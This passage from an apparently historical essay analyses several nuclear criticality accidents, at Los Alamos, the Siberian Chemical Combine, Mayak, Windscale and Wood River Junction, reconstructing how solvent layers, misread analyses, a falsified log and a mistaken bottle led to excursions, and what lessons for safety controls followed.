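McLaughlin and colleagues give slightly different amounts, with 3.1 kg in the organic layer and 60 g in the aqueous layer. But their concentration for the fully mixed tank, 6.8 g per litre, fits the laboratory's higher total, while their own amounts would give about 6.4 g per litre.

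The tank was critical only during mixing. At 20 g per litre, the organic layer would have become critical when about 210 mm thick, but it was 203 mm thick. The fully mixed liquid would also have been subcritical, at just under the concentration limit of 7.3 g per litre.

A correct figure for the total plutonium would have alarmed the staff, since 3.37 kg is nearly seven times the minimum critical mass. But they could not have worked out from it how close the tank was to criticality. Dividing the total by the volume would have given a reassuringly low concentration. They would also have needed to know how the plutonium was divided between the two liquids and how thick the upper layer was.

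The layer could hold so much plutonium without going critical because it was flat. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a sphere of the same solution would have gone critical with 0.84 kg of plutonium-239, in a volume of about 46 litres. The flat layer needed about three and a half times as much plutonium.

The laboratory estimated that the layer was about 5 dollars below critical. About 0.21% of plutonium-239's neutrons are delayed, so this is a shortfall of roughly 1% in k. The one-group formula, again with M² at 30 square centimetres, gives a slightly larger shortfall of 1.2 to 1.7% for a layer 7 mm too thin, depending on how well the liquid underneath reflects neutrons.

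### The seconds after the stirrer started

At 4:35 p.m. on the last working day before the New Year holiday, Kelley was standing on a two-step ladder and looking into the tank through a sight glass. He started the stirrer to mix the two liquids. Its blades forced the aqueous liquid outwards and up the wall, which pushed in the edge of the organic layer and thickened its centre.

The laboratory's investigators calculated that the layer would have become clearly supercritical if it had thickened by an average of 10 mm, or only 5%, while its radius shrank by 13 mm and its volume stayed the same. If the 7 mm it lacked to be critical corresponded to 5 dollars of reactivity, this movement would have taken the layer roughly two dollars above critical, well past prompt critical.

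There was a blue flash and a muffled bang. The shock shifted the tank about 10 mm at its supports and knocked Kelley off the ladder, but the tank did not rupture. The investigators used the amount of molybdenum-99, a fission product, in the liquid to estimate that 1.5 × 10^17 fissions had occurred. McLaughlin and colleagues think gas bubbles ended the surge. The stirrer then distorted the layer further and mixed it with the liquid below, so the reaction could not start again.

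In tests in a similar vessel, a stirrer reached its full speed of 60 revolutions a minute without noticeable delay. The surface was visibly moving after one second, and the liquid was violently agitated after two or three seconds. From these tests, McLaughlin and colleagues infer that the layer could have become critical in about one second, which means reactivity rose at around 5 dollars per second.

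At 5 dollars per second, the layer would have reached prompt critical after 1.2 seconds, and they calculated a surge of 2.2 × 10^17 fissions ending 0.45 seconds later. This is almost 50% more than the measured number. A rate of 2 dollars per second would give the right number of fissions, but the layer would have taken three seconds to reach prompt critical, and the stirrer would have mixed the liquids by then. They therefore suppose that reactivity rose somewhat more slowly than 5 dollars per second and that stirring cut the excursion short within about three seconds. This makes the general sequence credible, but it was reconstructed from a test vessel, and nobody measured the shape of the layer in the real tank.

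Physical evidence supports the view that the reaction took place in the upper layer. Neutrons had made a steel baffle inside the tank radioactive, and the activity peaked about 2.5 cm below the middle of the organic layer. The size of the surge also agrees with the later CRAC and SILENE experiments, in which researchers deliberately produced excursions in solutions. When the reactivity exceeded half a dollar, the first surge in these experiments produced about 10^15 fissions per litre, unless the reaction grew extremely fast. The Los Alamos surge produced 0.94 × 10^15 per litre of organic liquid.

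The layer's distance from criticality is less certain than the figures in millimetres imply. The laboratory read the critical thickness from curves for plutonium in water and adjusted it for the tank's width and for substances that absorb neutrons. The 1959 report gives the tank's width as 96.5 cm, while McLaughlin and colleagues give 1 metre. In a tank 1 metre wide, 160 litres would form a layer 204 mm thick, close to the reported figure. In the narrower tank, the layer would be 219 mm thick and supercritical before the stirrer started. The 1-metre width is probably closer to the truth, but an error of a few percent in width or volume would be as large as the whole margin below criticality.

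Kelley apparently turned the stirrer off and on again before he ran outside. In *Los Alamos Criticality Accident, December 30, 1958*, a version of the findings for the trade journal *Nucleonics*, Paxton, Baker and colleagues considered whether this had set off a second, weaker surge. Kelley had noticed a rumble when the stirrer restarted, and the radiation recordings did not rule out two surges close together. But nobody reported a second flash, and the stirrer also rumbled in normal use. They also doubted that the layers could have re-formed in the few seconds the stirrer was off. This is a strong argument, because the liquids had earlier taken two and a half minutes to separate.

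Two colleagues found Kelley outside. He said he was burning up. Suspecting an acid burn, they led him back past the tank to a shower, and one of them switched off the stirrer on the way. An alarm in a building 53 metres away had detected the radiation. Monitoring staff first searched the room for spilled plutonium because they thought a criticality accident was very unlikely. They realised what had happened only when they measured strong gamma radiation near the tank.

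Kelley went into deep shock within 15 minutes of the accident, regained consciousness after about six hours and died after about 35 hours, mainly from damage to his heart. The laboratory estimated the dose to his upper body at 12,000 rem, plus or minus 50%. His two colleagues received 134 and 53 rem and suffered no apparent ill effects.

### Where the plutonium came from

The laboratory's investigators concluded that most of the plutonium had come from the solids in the two vessels that bypassed the filters. In a 1971 summary, reproduced in Trinity Atomic Web Site's *Radiation Exposures Over 15 REM (Whole-Body)*, the US Atomic Energy Commission was more cautious, writing that nitric acid "probably" washed plutonium-bearing solids out of a second tank.

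Shipman (1961) wrote in *A Radiation Fatality Resulting from Massive Over-exposure to Neutrons and Gamma Rays*, a medical account of the case, that with each batch a little more plutonium went into the equipment than came out. Staff assumed the difference had gone down the drain, but over the years the system had kept almost 3 kg of it "bit by bit". Butcher (1988), in a safety bulletin for Y-12 plant staff, also presumed a gradual build-up, of 3.23 kg over seven and a half years.

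These explanations are compatible, because the first concerns how the plutonium moved during the inventory and the second how it got into the equipment. The evidence for the first is good. Investigators could trace the transfers from vessel to vessel, and the plutonium they found in the solvent was in a chemical form consistent with being bound to the breakdown products of tributyl phosphate. That form is more likely if the plutonium came from solids left by used solvent than if it came from a misdirected batch of purified solution.

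Some plutonium must also have built up over time. At 0.1 g per litre, it would take more than 30,000 litres of solution to supply 3.3 kg, and Butcher gives the area's normal inventory as only 0.1 kg. How long the build-up took is much less certain. Over seven and a half years, the equipment would have had to retain little more than 1 g a day, which staff could easily have mistaken for ordinary loss. But the plant's yearly inventory involved cleaning the vessels and analysing the solids. If staff did this thoroughly at the end of 1957, the whole amount must have built up in a single year, at about 9 g a day. Otherwise, some of it may have been there longer and been missed in earlier inventories.

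The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory also mentions "long-term holdups" for administrative reasons. Some material waited in the equipment because staff had to balance certain plutonium accounts before they could process material belonging to others. Staff may therefore have knowingly delayed processing part of the 3 kg, although they did not know how much there was. Shipman gives no measurements that would distinguish this delayed material from unnoticed losses. His explanation that plutonium built up slowly is plausible, but the number of years it took remains a guess.

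### The review a month earlier

The laboratory's Nuclear Criticality Safety Committee had reviewed the entire plutonium plant about a month before the accident. The laboratory was already planning to replace the large tanks with narrow pipe sections, 15 cm wide and 3 metres long, so that safety would depend less on operators keeping batches small. It expected to install the pipes in June and July 1959. Until then the plant would rely on administrative controls, which had worked for more than seven years and which the committee considered acceptable for another six to eight months.

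After the review, the laboratory immediately stressed the existing controls again, improved its methods for sampling solids, replaced one product vessel with one of a safer shape, and began work on better training and gamma-ray alarms. But staff thought the solvent process relatively safe because little plutonium passed through it. A small throughput slows the buildup of plutonium, but a large amount can still collect over time. If plutonium had been collecting during the years without an accident, those years were poor evidence that the controls were keeping the tanks safe.

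A committee of Atomic Energy Commission officials attributed the accident directly to Kelley's errors. *Nucleonics* reported this beside the article by Paxton and colleagues, and added that there had been some disagreement over how strongly to blame him. His supervisor had outlined the procedure before work began that day. Kelley, an experienced man with a reputation for following directions, had combined several batches instead of handling them one at a time. The officials thought he may have done so to make the inventory easier and the process neater. They also thought closer supervision might have prevented the accident. Shipman thought Kelley might have introduced shortcuts over the years without his supervisors' knowledge.

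The accident could not have happened without combining the batches, but anyone who trusted the expected figures would have thought this harmless. The 97 g expected in the collecting tank was about a fifth of the present mass limit of 0.48 kg for plutonium nitrate solution. The rule mattered most if those figures were wrong, because staff would have discovered the missing kilograms by filtering and sampling the solids from each vessel separately.

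According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the laboratory brought forward the installation of the narrow equipment and restarted operations after about six weeks. It also planned to block spare transfer lines, which had made it easier to combine the contents of different vessels. It considered adding neutron absorbers to its large equipment, but a dissolved absorber might not divide between the two liquid layers in the same way as the plutonium, and plutonium could deposit on the surfaces of solid absorbers. Staff also began to calibrate neutron detectors that could reveal abnormal plutonium deposits from outside the equipment.

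## 1963 to 1970: solvent that collected unseen

The staff at Los Alamos knew that Kelley's tank contained organic liquid, because it was used to treat solvent, and were wrong only about how much plutonium was in it. In three later accidents, at two Soviet plants and one British one, solvent collected in equipment that staff believed held only aqueous solution. The solvent extracted uranium or plutonium from the solutions it touched, until it held a far higher concentration than the designers had allowed for.

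### Siberian Chemical Combine, 2 December 1963

The Siberian Chemical Combine at Seversk, near Tomsk, purified uranium enriched to 90%. Operators moved liquids by vacuum, and small amounts of solution regularly entered the vacuum lines as drops and condensation. More entered when a process vessel occasionally overflowed. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the plant put two traps in the vacuum line to catch this liquid, with a holding vessel as a backup. All three were 50 cm wide with rounded bottoms, and each held about 100 litres.

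Each of these vessels drained automatically when its level indicator detected an electrically conductive liquid at a set height. The system then drew off a litre or two from a trap, or emptied the whole holding vessel, where the set height was twice as great.

The designers had assumed that only aqueous solution, which conducts well, would reach the vessels. But operators used the same vacuum system to transfer tributyl phosphate and other organic liquids, which conduct very poorly. Solvent floated on the aqueous solution, and no amount of solvent triggered the indicators. Enough aqueous solution still arrived to make the traps drain up to four times a day, so the equipment would have appeared to be working.

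Whenever more aqueous solution flowed in, it mixed briefly with the solvent, which extracted some of its uranium. The holding vessel had the most room for this to continue unnoticed. By the night of 2 December, the vessel had not emptied for eight days and contained about 65 litres of solvent at 33 g of uranium per litre. The solvent held 2.14 kg of uranium, of which 1.93 kg was uranium-235, more than twice the minimum critical mass. The plant steam-cleaned the vessels every month, so McLaughlin and colleagues presume that the liquids had built up quickly.

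At 11:45 p.m. a radiation detector set off the alarm in a corridor where nobody routinely worked, and staff cleared the surrounding area. Surveys traced the radiation to the holding vessel. Over the next 195 minutes the vessel had 11 long, weak excursions, about 20 minutes apart.

The staff still believed the vessel held mainly aqueous liquid, which misled them during the recovery. When they switched off the vacuum system at 3:45 a.m., some of the concentrated solvent that the earlier excursions had thrown into the vacuum lines ran back into the vessel and caused four more excursions. The last died away at about 8 a.m.

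At 3 p.m. they poured in 30 litres of cadmium nitrate solution. The cadmium stayed in its water, which sank through the solvent and settled at the bottom. If the vessel had held an aqueous solution, the cadmium would have mixed with the uranium and absorbed neutrons. Los Alamos had foreseen this kind of difficulty when it considered adding absorbers to its large tanks after Kelley's death.

The addition did make the vessel slightly subcritical, mainly by changing the shape of the solvent. The vessel's rounded bottom, a hemisphere 50 cm across, holds about 33 litres, so the cadmium solution nearly filled it and pushed the solvent up into the straight-sided part. There, 65 litres of solvent would form a flat-ended cylinder 33 cm deep, with about 8% more surface than the same volume has when it fills the vessel from the bottom, so more neutrons escaped.

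Anyone who thought the vessel held aqueous solution would naturally have assumed that the cadmium had made the contents safe to drain. The staff lowered a hose to the bottom and began to siphon. The cadmium solution came out first, the solvent sank back into its more compact shape, and a sixteenth excursion followed. Siphoning from the top would have removed uranium while leaving the cadmium solution in place. The staff continued siphoning after the excursion until the vessel was empty.

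No one received as much as 5 rem. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate about 6 × 10^16 fissions in their account of the accident but list 1.6 × 10^16 in a summary table. Both figures are far below the total for the Y-12 drum.

### Mayak, 10 December 1968

Staff at Mayak found the solvent before the accident, but regarded it as a contaminant to remove and did not realise it held most of the plutonium.

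Two 1,000-litre tanks in a basement collected very dilute aqueous waste, with less than 1 g of plutonium per litre. In another part of the basement, researchers were testing how well various organic solvents purified plutonium. The original pipework kept these solvents out of the waste tanks, but after later changes, solvent could get in if operators opened certain valves in the wrong order, if a stop valve failed and let it through the vacuum and vent lines, or if some remained in the extraction equipment when staff intentionally transferred aqueous solution. Two solvents had reached tank 2 since its last cleaning and formed a layer on top of the waste.

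Each tank had a neutron detector to monitor the plutonium concentration and reveal any sediment. Because sediment sinks, the detector was near the bottom, far from a layer floating on 800 litres of liquid.

On the evening of 10 December, the shift supervisor told an operator to sample tank 2 before sending its contents for plutonium recovery. The sampling device was broken, so the operator lowered a glass vial on a line through an opening at the top. The laboratory measured about 0.6 g of plutonium per litre. For 800 litres, this gave a total of 480 g, above the tank's limit of 400 g. The rules required two further samples, and both vials contained two liquids. The supervisor had the organic liquid poured off before the samples went to the laboratory.

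The clean-up quantities that McLaughlin and colleagues report allow an estimate of the tank's contents. About 29 litres of solvent had come out, including an estimated 16 litres that the accident spilled or ejected. At 55 g of plutonium per litre, this solvent contained 1.6 kg. The remaining 770 litres or so were aqueous liquid with only 0.5 g per litre, and would have contained just under 400 g. The tank therefore held about 2 kg of plutonium, four times the amount calculated from the first sample and five times the limit. But the aqueous liquid alone was probably within the limit, and the second pair of samples could have measured only that liquid because the solvent was gone.

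The supervisor opened the tank and saw the layer. He did not wait for the new analyses. He knew the equipment downstream could not treat organic solution, so he decided to remove the solvent first and then move some of the aqueous liquid to tank 1 to bring tank 2 within its limit.

The solvent was safe while it was spread across the tank, but it could become dangerous if it was gathered into a narrower space. If the tank was about as tall as it was wide, 29 litres would have formed a layer only 3 cm thick, below the 5 cm minimum for a critical layer surrounded by water.

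The operators did this with two rubber hoses and a 20-litre glass bottle. One hose led from the bottle to the vacuum line on tank 1, and the other went down into tank 2. When the bottle was full, they were to pour it into a 60-litre steel vessel that normally held very dilute waste. The plant's rules strictly prohibited both improvised equipment like this and vessels without favourable geometry, and obeying them would have protected the operators whatever was in the solvent.

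The liquid they drew up was dark brown, which indicated a high plutonium concentration. They collected about 17 litres and poured it into the steel vessel. The second time, the hose began to bring up a mixture of solvent and water, so they stopped and one of them went to ask the supervisor what to do. The supervisor told him to continue, so he carefully adjusted the hose's depth and collected almost 20 litres more. At 10:35 p.m. he had nearly finished pouring when he saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat. He dropped the bottle and ran.

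Measurements in a reconstruction by McLaughlin and colleagues imply that the solvent in the vessel was by then about 37 cm wide and 26 cm deep. The excursion produced roughly 3 × 10^16 fissions and gave the operator a dose of about 700 rem. Both his legs and one hand were later amputated, and he was still alive 31 years afterwards.

Everyone evacuated to an underground tunnel between two buildings. At 11:50 p.m., when no one was in the area, instruments near the vessel recorded a second, much weaker excursion, possibly because the solution had cooled or released gas.

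The shift supervisor then insisted on going back. The radiation control supervisor resisted but went with him. Radiation levels kept rising as they approached the basement, and the radiation control supervisor told him to go no further. The shift supervisor tricked his colleague into leaving and went in alone. Nobody saw what he did next, but solution on the floor suggests he tried either to take the vessel off its platform or to pour its contents down the stairs into a drain. His actions caused the third and largest excursion, of about 10^17 fissions. He came out covered in plutonium solution, having received about 2,450 rem, and died a month later.

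McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one death in the accident record to a supervisor's excessive concern to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. They do not name the accident, but the description fits this one. Such concern would help explain why the supervisor hurried to correct an excess he believed to be 80 g, but not why he returned to a vessel that had already become critical.

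A recovery team first studied the plant's records and radiation readings and interviewed the staff. By 7 a.m. they had emptied the vessel into several narrow containers, using a portable vacuum pump and a long-handled hose.

### Windscale, 24 August 1970

Windscale, in north-west England, recovered plutonium from scrap by dissolving it in batches of about 300 g. Staff adjusted each batch to 6 or 7 g per litre, too dilute to become critical in any volume. A vacuum then lifted about 50 litres of solution into a closed transfer vessel 61 cm wide and 69 cm high. When the vacuum was released, the batch drained down a pipe to a feeder, which supplied the narrow solvent extraction columns.

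The transfer vessel was supposed to be empty between batches, but a trap in the pipe below held back any solvent that got into the vessel. The pipe dropped 7.6 metres before rising again to the feeder, like the bend under a sink. The liquid in this trap acted as a seal while the vacuum was on and prevented contamination from flowing back.

Daniels, Howells and Hughes, in *Criticality Incident—August 24, 1970, Windscale Works*, give the density of the aqueous solution as 1.3 g per millilitre and that of the solvent as 0.96. To escape, solvent would have had to fill the pipe below the vessel right down to the bend and push up the 7.6 metres of aqueous solution on the other side. The two columns balance when

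7.6 m × 1.3 = h × 0.96, which gives h = 10.3 m

The solvent would therefore have had to stand 2.7 metres above the feeder's inlet. *A Review of Criticality Incidents Within the European Community* (Evans, 1984) places that inlet 30 cm below the base of the transfer vessel, so the solvent would have had to reach 2.4 metres above the base of a vessel less than 70 cm high. It could never drain by its own weight. Each aqueous batch was heavier than the solvent, so it sank to the bottom and ran out underneath.

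Investigators never established where the solvent came from. The official Board of Enquiry thought that traces had most likely arrived in liquids the plant recycled, and had gradually collected. Judging by its chemical breakdown, the solvent had been there for a long time before the accident. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it built up over one or two years, whereas Evans thinks it had probably been there for several.

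The plutonium may have collected much faster. Each batch lost some of its plutonium to the solvent, and Evans reports a calculation that as few as 18 batches could have raised the concentration in 40 litres of solvent to 55 g per litre. Each would have left behind an average of about 120 g, over a third of its plutonium. The solvent would have taken up less as it approached saturation, and Daniels and colleagues estimate that the last batch added about 30 g. Staff periodically flushed the plant with acid, which would probably have washed some plutonium out of the solvent but left the solvent in place, so the concentration may have risen and fallen several times before the accident.

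### Finding out what was in the vessel

The alarm sounded at 6:15 p.m., near the end of a lift from the conditioner, the tank where staff adjusted the concentration. The two men in the building left at once and received no more than 2 rad each. Radiation measurements showed that the excursion had produced only about 10^15 fissions and lasted about 5 to 10 seconds. They later indicated that it had occurred in the transfer vessel.

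The investigators could not explain this. The solution was too dilute to become critical, and a 300 g batch contained only about half the minimum critical mass. They siphoned 30 to 40 litres from the feeder and found fission products, but the plutonium concentration was the normal 6 g per litre. Most of the plutonium responsible was therefore probably still in the transfer vessel. They feared it was there as solids, perhaps tens of kilograms.

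The small size of the excursion made them more cautious. It had released too little energy to stop itself by boiling, expansion or bubbles, so something else must have stopped it, and they did not know what. The vessel might be only just subcritical, in which case any disturbance, or even a nearby object that reflected neutrons, might set off a larger excursion.

They used gamma rays to image the vessel from outside and found liquid in it. They then cut a 15 cm hole through the concrete roof, opened the vacuum line and lowered a purpose-built fibre-optic viewing device into the vessel. A probe that located the liquid by its electrical conductivity gave an unusually low reading, which, according to Evans, was the first indication that the liquid was not aqueous. Low conductivity had also hidden the solvent in Siberia, where the level indicators gave only yes-or-no readings and no one was looking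 for a weak signal.

The investigators removed the liquid through a thin plastic tube, 2.5 litres at a time. It was about 39 or 40 litres of solvent containing some 2.15 kg of plutonium. They found another 7 litres in a neighbouring transfer vessel, at 45 g of plutonium per litre. A parallel process line, which had been shut down for some time, had 12 litres of solvent in one of its traps, but at only 1.5 g per litre.

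### The few seconds after a transfer

Finding the plutonium did not explain why the reaction had started and stopped. The solvent layer was subcritical by itself, and the vessel could not have drained fast enough to end the reaction within ten seconds. The investigators built a transparent plastic replica of the vessel and watched how non-radioactive liquids moved through it. They then used the Monte Carlo method, which simulates the paths of many neutrons through a model of the vessel, to calculate the reactivity of the arrangements they had seen. The stages below combine Evans's timings with the changes in reactivity that McLaughlin and colleagues report.

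| Stage | Time | Arrangement of the liquids | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | About 4 minutes | A jet of dilute aqueous solution falls through the solvent, and a band of emulsion forms beneath it | Subcritical |
| Final rush | About 2 seconds | The last of the batch hits the upper wall and the emulsion remains | Subcritical |
| Flow stops | The next few seconds | The jet has gone but the emulsion remains | About 5 dollars higher than during filling |
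| Separation | Complete after 5 to 10 seconds | Solvent floats on clear aqueous solution | 10 to 15 dollars below the peak |

During filling, the jet lowered the vessel's reactivity by making a hole in the middle of the solvent, where a neutron is most likely to cause another fission. The emulsion raised reactivity, probably because it spread some of the plutonium-rich solvent through extra liquid and so made the layer thicker. When the flow stopped, the hole closed before the emulsion had collapsed, so for a few seconds the vessel was more reactive than before or after. The liquids would have gone through similar stages in earlier transfers, but with less plutonium in the solvent, until one more batch took the peak in reactivity just past critical.

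It is less clear how far past critical the vessel went. Daniels and colleagues thought it had probably become prompt critical, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues describe it as slightly supercritical. The second description fits the evidence better. A prompt critical surge like those in the CRAC and SILENE experiments would have produced about 10^15 fissions per litre, but at Windscale about 40 litres of solvent produced that many in total. A reaction growing on prompt neutrons would normally have produced a much larger surge long before the emulsion had time to collapse.

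Daniels, Williams and Eaton (2024) used a computer model in *Steady-state analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident* to calculate that the vessel probably held about 39.0 litres of solvent and needed an emulsion 6.5 cm thick to become critical. That thickness is within the range of earlier estimates, about 5 to 7.6 cm. In *Transient analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident*, the same researchers simulated how the surge developed. The simulation closest to the real accident had 39.75 litres of solvent and an emulsion at most 5.4 cm thick, and produced 9 × 10^14 fissions. Of the quantities they varied, solvent volume and emulsion thickness affected the result by far the most. The models support the explanation from the plastic replica but do not establish the exact arrangement, because several combinations would have produced a similar excursion.

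### Could anyone have calculated the risk?

The plant had met all the conditions of its clearance to operate. Evans attributes the accident to a kind of solvent build-up that nobody had anticipated, and says that 15 years of operation had given no evidence that it could happen. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the plant had been recovering plutonium from residues for only six of those years and, as at Los Alamos, material could collect during years without an accident.

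McLaughlin and colleagues consider the accident an excellent example of why calculating the probability of a criticality accident in a specific process is impracticable. Investigators struggled to explain it even when they knew which vessel it had happened in. An analyst working in advance would have had to think of solvent entering the vessel, a safety feature holding it there, dilute batches enriching it, and an emulsion that lasted a few seconds. The analyst would then have had to estimate a probability for each step, and the plant had no data for doing so.

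This is a good argument against trusting a calculated probability, but it does not show that the hazard was unforeseeable. In 1959 Los Alamos published its findings on Kelley's death, so by 1970 the nuclear industry had known for 11 years that solvent could concentrate plutonium in a tank meant for dilute solutions. Even without knowing how likely solvent was to enter the transfer vessel, a reviewer could have asked what would happen if it did.

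The Board of Enquiry recommended that every vessel without a safe shape have some means of detecting and removing accumulated plutonium. The plant installed neutron monitors on those vessels and added drain points to the traps so that staff could empty them periodically. According to Evans, staff had found no further significant quantities of solvent by 1984.

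## 1960 to 1978: wrong figures and mistaken containers

Nobody at Windscale had measured the plutonium in the transfer vessel before the accident. In five other accidents between 1960 and 1978, a laboratory had analysed the material, or the person who last handled it knew what he had put in the container. But the next person used a different figure or picked up the wrong container, so the plant exceeded limits it appeared to meet.

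At the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963 and at Mayak in 1965, staff made honest mistakes with laboratory results. At Mayak in 1960, an engineer falsified a log. At Wood River Junction in 1964 and the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978, operators apparently did not check what was in a container before they used it. A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent the others.

### Siberian Chemical Combine, 30 January 1963

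This part of the Siberian plant recovered 90% enriched uranium from waste that arrived as a dry precipitate. Operators weighed out a batch, dissolved it in nitric acid in a vessel 32 cm wide, and drew the solution through a filter into a collection vessel 39 cm wide. Neither vessel had favourable geometry. The only control was a mass limit of 400 g of uranium in the dissolution vessel, and staff calculated the mass from the laboratory's analysis of the precipitate.

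McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the laboratory could report this analysis either in grams of uranium per kilogram of precipitate or as a fraction of the precipitate's mass. On 30 January two containers arrived with a reported fraction of about 0.18, which is 180 g per kg, but the shift supervisor wrote 18 g per kg in the work orders. An operator loaded 2 kg from one container and 5 kg from the other, believing the 7 kg contained 126 g of uranium. It contained about 1,260 g, three times the limit.

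The batch dissolved and passed into collection vessel 64-A without an accident, so staff still had a chance to find the mistake. They took a sample from 64-A, but when the operator telephoned the laboratory for the result, it gave him the figure for a different vessel. By coincidence, the solution in that vessel was ten times weaker, so the figure was about what he expected.

The second analysis should have been an independent check. It measured the solution instead of the precipitate, and the laboratory always reported it in grams per litre, so the original confusion over units could not recur. A correct result would have been ten times the figure expected from the work order. But the operator received only a number by telephone, and his main way of judging whether it belonged to 64-A was to compare it with that expected figure. The laboratory's wrong figure happened to agree with the supervisor's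 mistake, so the comparison did not reveal the mix-up. The operator and the laboratory could have caught it, whatever the figure, by confirming the vessel number as well as the result.

The second shift's supervisor then decided to use the solution in 64-A to dissolve the next batch. Procedures allowed this if the total uranium stayed within 400 g. The uranium figure for the next batch came from the same misread analysis, so the total again looked safe.

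| Uranium in the dissolution vessel | Implied by the misread analysis (g) | Actual (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reused from 64-A | 126 | about 1,260 |
| Second batch of precipitate | about 126 | about 1,255 |
| Total | about 250 | over 2,500 |
| Limit | 400 | 400 |

The actual total was close to the critical mass for a bare vessel 32 cm wide, but the reaction started only when operators filtered the solution, 10 litres at a time, into collection vessel 64-B, which was wider and so held the liquid in a more compact shape. With M² set at 30 cm² and the vessels' curved ends ignored, the one-group formula gives a k about 1.5% higher for 35.5 litres in the 39 cm vessel than in the 32 cm vessel.

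The first excursion came at 6:10 p.m. Part of the solution splashed into the pipes above, and another excursion followed each time it drained back and the contents cooled. Nine excursions occurred in about ten hours, producing a total of 7.9 × 10^17 fissions. Staff ended the excursions by draining part of the solution into 5-litre containers. Investigators found that 64-B had held 2,520 g of uranium in 35.5 litres. Four people who had stood 10 metres away received 6 to 17 rad.

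### Mayak, 16 December 1965

A similar mix-up happened at Mayak almost three years later, between two batches with nearly the same number. McLaughlin and colleagues report that batch 1726 was 44% uranium, but staff received the result for batch 1826, which was 0.32%. About 2.2 kg of uranium therefore went into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kg. At 0.32%, the same amount of residue would have contained only 16 g.

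Using a single unit in all reports would have prevented the Siberian supervisor's mistake but would not have helped at Mayak, where the result was correct and in the right units. Staff there needed a way to confirm that the result belonged to the material in front of them. A second measurement of the residue itself, such as a gamma-ray reading, could have exposed an error this large without relying on the batch number.

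### Mayak, 5 December 1960

The 1960 accident at Mayak began with a figure that an engineer knew to be false. The plant recovered plutonium from waste solutions by precipitating it with oxalate three times. The first took place in R0, a 180-litre vessel with a limit of 400 g of plutonium. Criticality safety for the whole sequence relied on this one limit, because all the later steps received their plutonium from R0.

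| Date | Plutonium entering R0 (g) | Plutonium leaving with waste liquid (g) | Running total (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 267 | 51 | 216 |
| 2 December | 176 | 21 | 371 |
| 2 December | 328 | 39 | 660 |
| 3 December | 46 | 24 | 682 |

The third delivery took R0 well over its limit, and staff added a fourth the next day. The shift production engineer then changed the log to show 400 g. On 4 December staff dissolved the precipitate and moved it to a smaller vessel, R2. The same engineer broke procedures again by adding 30 litres of solution containing 115 g of plutonium. Even according to the false log, R2 would then have contained more than 500 g. McLaughlin and colleagues put the true amount at 798 g, of which about 15 g left with waste liquid in the second precipitation.

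At about 10:25 p.m. on 5 December, an operator working alone began transferring the solution by vacuum from R2 to a holding vessel 35 cm wide. A nearby radiation detector began sounding intermittently. He left the transfer running and went out of the room to tell his supervisor. Shortly afterwards, the whole alarm system went off. McLaughlin and colleagues think leaving the room may have saved his life.

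The excursions continued for well over an hour. One theory was that each excursion interrupted the flow of solution, and the vacuum then drew in more. Staff switched off the vacuum, but the excursions went on. Shortly after midnight, three operators ran in during a lull and reset the valves in 10 to 12 seconds. Staff then drew 5 litres out of the holding vessel, which stopped the reaction. They took no more because the receiving vessel could also have become critical. There were about 2.5 × 10^17 fissions in all, and no one received more than about 2 rem.

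Staff later recovered more plutonium than even the true log accounts for. Their records imply that about 783 g remained in R2 before the transfer, but they collected 1,003 g from the vessels and bottles involved. McLaughlin and colleagues do not explain the extra 220 g. Measurement errors or plutonium left from earlier batches could explain it. The true figure of 682 g would still have shown that R0 was far over its limit, but nobody could have relied on it for the exact amount.

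The engineer already had the right figure, so clearer forms and better-labelled samples would not have stopped him. Only a measurement outside his control, or equipment that was safe whatever he wrote, could have protected the operators downstream. Immediately after the accident, the plant replaced the holding vessel with one of favourable geometry. For that vessel, this was a better remedy than an independent measurement, which can also be wrong or falsified.

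### Wood River Junction, 24 July 1964

United Nuclear Corporation had been running its plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, for four months. The plant recovered 93% enriched uranium from scrap, and staff kept many of its liquids in 11-litre plastic bottles. These were only 127 mm wide, narrow enough that even a concentrated solution would not go critical in one. Most held much weaker liquids, such as used trichloroethane, a solvent that removed traces of other organic liquids from the uranium solution. The used solvent normally contained 400 to 800 parts per million of uranium. To recover this uranium, operators shook the solvent by hand with sodium carbonate solution, in bottles weighing 14 to 18 kg.

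*Nuclear Incident at United Nuclear Corporation* (Allison, Shapiro and colleagues, 1964), the company's own investigation, traces how this changed. On 16 July an operator asked to use the tank where staff made up sodium carbonate, because it had an electric stirrer. The tank was 457 mm wide. His supervisor agreed, provided that they knew how much uranium the solvent contained. The supervisor set an informal limit of 800 parts per million, analysed samples from five bottles himself and picked one at about 750. In the following week, two operators each washed 10 to 12 bottles in the tank. A second supervisor was indignant when he heard about it but came to accept it. The third supervisor and the plant superintendent did not know about it.

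According to the *Compliance Investigation Report* (1964) by the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Compliance, the company's licence application had stated that no uranium would be used in this tank. The company's nuclear safety reviewer had last visited in February, before the plant started up, and nobody had audited criticality safety since.

On 23 July, staff took apart a blocked evaporator and found it plugged with uranium crystals. They melted the crystals with steam and drained the concentrated liquid into the ordinary 11-litre bottles, which had never held such a concentrated solution. The operator who filled one bottle labelled it "Bottle Y, concentrated liquor from evaporator" and put yellow posts and a rope around it.

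At about 6 p.m. the next day, an operator named Robert Peabody asked the shift supervisor, Clifford Smith, whether he should wash some trichloroethane. Smith said it was not necessary. Peabody carried Bottle Y up to the third floor anyway, perhaps only because he wanted an empty bottle, and poured its contents into the tank while the stirrer was running. Smith later reported that Peabody thought he had poured in trichloroethane.

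In *The Nuclear Aspects of the Accidental Criticality at Wood River Junction*, Nakache and Shapiro (1964) calculated from the uranium and sodium left after the accident that Peabody had added 11 litres of solution containing 2.8 kg of uranium (256 g per litre) to 41 litres of sodium carbonate solution. A bottle of trichloroethane at the informal limit would have held about 11 g of uranium. In their tests with a glass tank, a natural pour took about 20 seconds and the stirrer spread the liquid evenly within two. The bottle was nearly empty when the tank became critical. The excursion of about 10^17 fissions threw a fifth of the liquid out of the tank and knocked Peabody to the floor. He ran to the emergency building, about 140 metres from the plant, and died 49 hours after the accident.

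### Why the label did not help

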